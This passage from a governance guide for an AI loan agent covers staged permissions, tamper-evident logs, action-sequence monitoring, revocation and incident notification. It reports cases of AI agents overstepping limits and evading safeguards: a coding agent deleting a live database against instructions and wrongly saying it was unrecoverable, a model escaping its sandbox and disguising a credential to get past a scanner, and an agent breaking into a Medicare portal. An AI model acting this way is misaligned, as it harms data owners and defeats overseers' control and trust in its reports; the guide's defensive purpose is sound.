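| New model version | Anything about the agent's behaviour | All tests, then a period in shadow mode |
| New prompt | The same, including when the agent stops | All tests |
| New tool | Which data can reach which recipients | Tests of tool calls, disclosure and limits |
| New data source | Accuracy on those documents, and their labels | Accuracy and disclosure tests on files that use the source |
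| New user group | What users may see, how they word requests, and whether they notice errors | Disclosure tests with the new users' rights, and planted errors |

The last row matters if the lender starts with its best officers. They probably correct many of the agent's mistakes, so their good results don't show that new recruits would do as well with it.

Test results for rules that run outside the model still hold after a model change. For example, if the policy enforcement point blocked an offer of $10,001 under the old model, it will block one under the new model.

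Frequent model updates limit how much the lender can learn from live use. If the supplier changes the model every month and the agent sends 350 offers a month, no version can accumulate more than about 350 clean offers, which supports a bound no lower than 0.86%. The lender should therefore ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, and should keep a large set of past cases that it can rerun overnight, including some that the developers never see.

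Test scores also vary when nothing important has changed. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures this variation by rerunning identical tests and making small changes to the prompt. The lender can do the same with the current version before comparing it with a new one. If two runs on the same 200 files produce eight errors and then 13, a new version that makes 12 errors is not clearly better or worse.

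### Tying permissions to current evidence

Someone still has to notice a change and act on it. A November 2026 proposal would have software do much of this. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies. A test of last year's model may be perfectly genuine and still be irrelevant to this year's. At the lender, the method would work like this:

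1. Brandt's manager sets a ceiling, such as offers of up to $10,000.
2. The lender records the evidence that supports each permission, and the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the statement formats in the test.
3. When a condition changes, software identifies the evidence that no longer applies.
4. A policy written in advance determines what the remaining evidence supports, perhaps drafts only.
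5. The system gives the reduced permissions a new version number. The policy enforcement point refuses any offer that it authorised under the old number, including one already waiting to go out.

If new evidence arrives, the agent can regain permissions, but never above the ceiling.

Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker. In one test, the agent stayed the same but the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered. The prototype cut the agent's largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 and stopped live trading, then restored both when the market returned to normal. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. When the prototype cut the agent's authority after approving an order, the gateway rejected the order before it reached the broker.

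Another test applied two policies to identical evidence. The cautious one cut the order limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Someone using the method therefore still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

These tests show that the prototype follows its rules, not that the rules would prevent losses. Shajari designed the prototype and also ran the tests, which covered one simulated domain. People have to list what each piece of evidence depends on. If they leave something out, or nobody detects a change, the old permissions stay in force. Shajari also describes widening an agent's authority through sandbox, shadow and small live stages, and suggests that demotion may need to be faster than promotion, but tested neither idea. The method also doesn't account for an agent that can tell a test from real work and behaves better in the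 test, which is one reason to keep collecting evidence from live cases.

The lender can get part of the benefit with little work. It can store the model version and prompt with each set of test results, and set the policy enforcement point to block offers when the running model version or prompt doesn't match the tested one.

### How agents get promoted too early

Teams often test on easy cases without meaning to. Complete files from salaried applicants are the simplest to collect and grade, so they fill the test set, while applications abandoned halfway are never included. The lender should draw cases at random from everything it receives, then add difficult ones and report their results separately, since including them would distort the overall error rate.

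A good average can also hide one serious kind of error. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests customer-service agents built by other AI systems. Agents built by one of these systems averaged 72.8% on retail tasks, 55.9% on airline tasks and 48.2% on telecom tasks, but only 5.9% on banking tasks. The average of the four scores is about 46%, so a bank that relied on it would greatly overestimate how well the agents handle banking tasks.

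The lender's version might be harder to spot. Suppose the agent gets 970 of 1,000 recommendations right, but 20 of its 30 errors are wrongful refusals among the 60 self-employed applicants. It is 97% accurate overall but only 67% accurate for the self-employed. The lender should set separate limits for each important group and each kind of error, and withhold the agent from any group for which it exceeds a limit. The agent could go on drafting recommendations for salaried applicants while officers assess the self-employed without it.

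Deadlines undermine stages more than anything else does, because managers announce launch dates long before anyone has the evidence. Suppose the lender plans to widen the agent's actions on 1 September, but by then the agent has sent only 120 offers, none with a serious error. The upper bound on the serious error rate is 2.5%, which at full volume could mean about nine serious errors a month instead of three or four. If the lender wrote down the entry requirements before the stage began, the agent stays at five offers a day until it meets them. Brandt's manager can still overrule this, but the record he signs should give the bound as 2.5%.

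## Recording what the agent does and withdrawing its access

Once the loan agent can send $150,000 of offers a day, the lender needs to be able to find out what the agent did on any given day and withdraw its permissions within minutes. Good test results make the lender less likely to have to do either, but don't rule it out.

### The record of one action

Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. Meeting them requires a record from which an outsider, such as an auditor, can reconstruct the action without asking the developers.

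For the $18,000 offer to Grace Osei, the lender's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Dana Ruiz, loan officer |
| Agent | Loan agent, model version 6.2, prompt version 14 |
| Authority used | Token 918204, for one offer on application 51877 |
| Data read | Ruiz's approval of the loan, by reference number |
| Proposed action | Send the standard offer letter for application 51877 |
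| Rule applied | Rulebook version 31: an officer must approve offers above $10,000 |
| Approver | Lee, at 14:05, with a copy of the request he saw |
| Executed action | Emailed Osei an offer of $18,000 over four years at 9.7%, at 14:35 |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message |

The proposed and executed actions need separate fields because ordinary software turns the first into the second. If Osei received the wrong rate, an investigator could tell from these fields whether the agent had asked for the wrong letter or the software had filled in the right one incorrectly. The result also needs its own field, since a dropped connection can leave it unclear whether a payment went through.

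The lender can test the records each month by asking an internal auditor to explain what happened in ten of them, picked at random. If she has to ask an engineer for help, the records are missing a field.

### Protecting the log

The policy enforcement point should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. An agent could destroy evidence without trying to hide anything, for example by deleting old logs to free disk space. The lender should immediately copy each record to a separate system run by people who don't manage the agent.

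To make changes detectable, the logging software can chain the records together. Each record gets a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous record's fingerprint:

fingerprint of record n = H(record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

H is a function whose output changes if any part of its input does. Altering record 500 therefore changes the fingerprint of every later record. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the lender should store the latest one somewhere else every day.

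The chain can't reveal an action that nobody logged, so if the agent bypasses the policy enforcement point, the log will still look complete. The lender should therefore compare the log with other systems' records. For example, if the mail server sent 18 offers on a day when the log contains 17, somebody needs to find the offer that wasn't logged.

### Why the agent's explanation isn't proof

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He posted on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. He had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

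People had wrongly given the agent access to the live database, and only an instruction protected the data. Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working with the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a planning-only mode for the agent.

An investigator who relied on the agent's account would have given up on recoverable data. A model's explanation of what it did can be as unreliable as its reasons for a recommendation. The lender should keep these explanations because they can help an investigator decide where to look, but it should label them as written by the agent and check them against the tool calls.

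### How long to keep the log

The lender has to keep records long enough to answer a challenge, but the GDPR requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs. Regulation B generally requires US lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, organisations using these systems will generally have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months.

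Short retention can also destroy the evidence of a fault that takes time to surface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, through a review of billions of old agent runs. If it had deleted its records after 30 days, the records of the breach would already have been gone.

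Logging reference numbers instead of documents reduces the conflict and keeps the log small. An agent that makes 10,000 tool calls a month produces 250,000 entries in 25 months, or about 500 megabytes if each entry takes up two kilobytes. Temporary copies of prompts and search results hold far more personal data and are less often needed, so the lender could delete them after 30 days.

A reference number is useless if the lender deletes the bank statement it refers to while someone can still dispute the decision. After a complaint or an incident, the lender should suspend deletion only for the files involved.

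A compact log is also easier to search. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 dedicated processors to review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

### Monitoring sequences of actions

A reviewer who looks at one log entry at a time can miss what the agent is working towards. OpenAI had this problem when staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that earlier models usually stopped when their sandbox blocked them, while this one often kept trying.

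In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results publicly. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner.

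Nobody had granted the model either kind of access. The sandbox and the scanner both failed, and OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't covered this behaviour. OpenAI caught it because only a limited group was using the model and that use was monitored. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

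Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that all the misses were low in severity. It gives no counts, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. The severity ratings are also questionable, because in one of the misses the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. At a lender, an agent's attempt to open other customers' files would deserve a higher severity rating.

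The lender's monitoring can start with simple rules. It could pause a session when the agent:

- makes three blocked calls;
- is refused some data and then tries another route to it;
- requests records about more than one applicant;
- works much faster than usual.

The second rule would probably have stopped the model that disguised the credential, as long as the monitor could detect that both attempts targeted the same data. If the lender uses a second model as a monitor, it should give that model the tool calls but not the applicants' documents, as Anthropic does with its automated reviewer.

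OpenAI's monitor alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. That is reasonable when the user is a researcher who understands the task. At the lender, an officer with files waiting has a reason to dismiss every alarm, so someone outside the lending team should decide whether to restart the session.

### Renewing access and removing abandoned agents

Helen Brandt's approval expires on 11 July 2027. Before renewing it, she should review what has changed since January, including incidents, error rates, the model version and which permissions the agent used. If the agent hasn't used a permission in six months, the lender should remove it unless someone can name the task that needs it. An agent that helps with an annual filing, for example, may need a permission for only one month a year.

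If Brandt only has to click "continue" to renew the agent's access, almost every permission will stay in place. The system should instead require her to confirm the agent's purpose and each permission. It should also send reminders 30 days before access expires, so that the expiry doesn't surprise the officers who use the agent.

Brandt may also leave before the approval expires. The lender can link its staff records to its agent inventory so that, when she leaves, the agent passes to her manager for ten working days. If nobody signs a new approval within that time, the agent stops.

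Once a month, software should compare the inventory with the credentials in use. A credential with no inventory entry may belong to an unregistered agent, and an entry with no recent activity may describe a project that ended. Removing an agent means deleting its accounts, keys, scheduled jobs, standing delegations and stored memory, and getting the supplier to delete its copies. If the lender deletes only the program, anyone who finds the agent's key can still use it.

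### How to withdraw access

Suppose a faulty update to the policy enforcement point lets the agent request credit reports on people whose applications closed months ago. An alarm goes off at 10:00. The lender should take these steps:

1. **Stop new tasks.** An operator disables the button that starts an assessment and the overnight job.
2. **Revoke tokens.** The authorization server cancels the agent's current tokens and refuses to issue new ones.
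3. **Cut off delegated agents.** The document reader has its own token, so the server must also cancel every token that derives from the loan agent's authority.
4. **Hold queued actions.** The mail program keeps unsent offers, and approvals that officers have already given lapse.
5. **Preserve evidence.** An engineer copies the logs, the faulty rules and the agent's settings, and suspends automatic deletion.
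6. **Reverse what can be reversed.** Staff delete the extra reports and ask the credit bureau to correct its record of the requests.
7. **Notify.** The lender tells the data owner, the bureau and anyone else whom the law or a contract requires it to tell.

The first four steps should take minutes, and the lender can run them at the same time. The lender copies the evidence before the repairs because a repair changes the data an investigator needs. People or ordinary software should make the repairs, since the agent may still have whatever fault caused the problem.

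Some effects of an agent's actions will remain after its access is withdrawn. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries.

Any officer on duty should be able to stop the agent, but only Brandt should be able to restart it, or her manager in the case of sending offers. Officers will hesitate to stop the agent if they have no other way to handle applications, so the lender needs a plan for covering the 83 hours of work a month that the agent saves. It should also rehearse withdrawing the agent's access every few months and measure how long the agent keeps acting after someone gives the order.

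### The delay after revocation

Revoking a token doesn't always stop it from working. Many services check a token locally, which means that they verify its signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. Such a service keeps accepting a cancelled token until it expires:

maximum further actions = actions per minute × minutes left on the token

If the agent takes two actions a minute, a 60-minute token allows it up to 2 × 60 = 120 further actions after its access is withdrawn, while a 5-minute token allows up to 2 × 5 = 10. The agent has to renew the shorter token 12 times as often, which adds little overhead to a loan assessment.

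A service can close the gap by checking every call with the authorization server. Each call then takes slightly longer, and work stops whenever the server is down. Those drawbacks are worth accepting for payments but may not be for routine reading. The lender can also block the agent at the policy enforcement point, even if its tokens are still valid. In the credit report example, the policy enforcement point is faulty, so the lender also needs the short-lived tokens.

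Slow detection can allow more actions after a fault than slow revocation does. If an agent takes two actions a minute, shortening its access token's lifetime from 60 minutes to five prevents at most 110 actions, while noticing the fault an hour earlier prevents 120.

Revocation only works on access that somebody granted. An agent that breaks into a system may not be using a token, so cancelling its tokens does not close the opening it used. The operator has to stop the running program and cut its network connection, then tell the system's owner, who may not know about the break-in.

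### The Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It could use the open internet, but nobody had given it access to non-public government data. After failing to get such data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

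The portal refused some of the agent's requests too, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent then found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government described the impact as minor.

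Services Australia's portal was an old system with an unpatched flaw, and OpenAI's safeguards did not stop its agent from exploiting it. Neither organisation noticed at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

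OpenAI discovered the breach in a review that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The documents tabled in parliament show where the time went:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
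| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The 29 days before OpenAI sent it are harder to excuse. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information.

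OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Kwon also described new real-time monitoring, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this let the company notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The minister for government services asked for the old portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

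In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose full report it hasn't published. It plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly, and expects to bring legislation to parliament in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines and creates no duty yet. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no criminal investigation.

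### Notifying before all the facts are in

If an incident exposes personal data covered by the GDPR, the lender must generally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless harm to people is unlikely. The lender can send any remaining details later.

An early notice can be wrong. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister said the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared normal. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state sites. A company may also fear that announcing a flaw will help attackers before anyone can fix it.

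The lender can manage both problems by sending the first notice privately to the affected organisation's security team and separating what it has confirmed from what it is still checking. For example, it could write the same morning that its agent had requested credit reports without permission since the faulty update, that it had stopped the agent at 10:04, and that it didn't yet know how many people were affected but would send a count by the next day.

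The lender should also prepare a contact list in advance, with a named person and a phone number at the credit bureau, the model's supplier and each regulator. Someone should call the numbers twice a year to check that they still work. If nobody confirms receipt of a notice within an hour, the lender should try another person.
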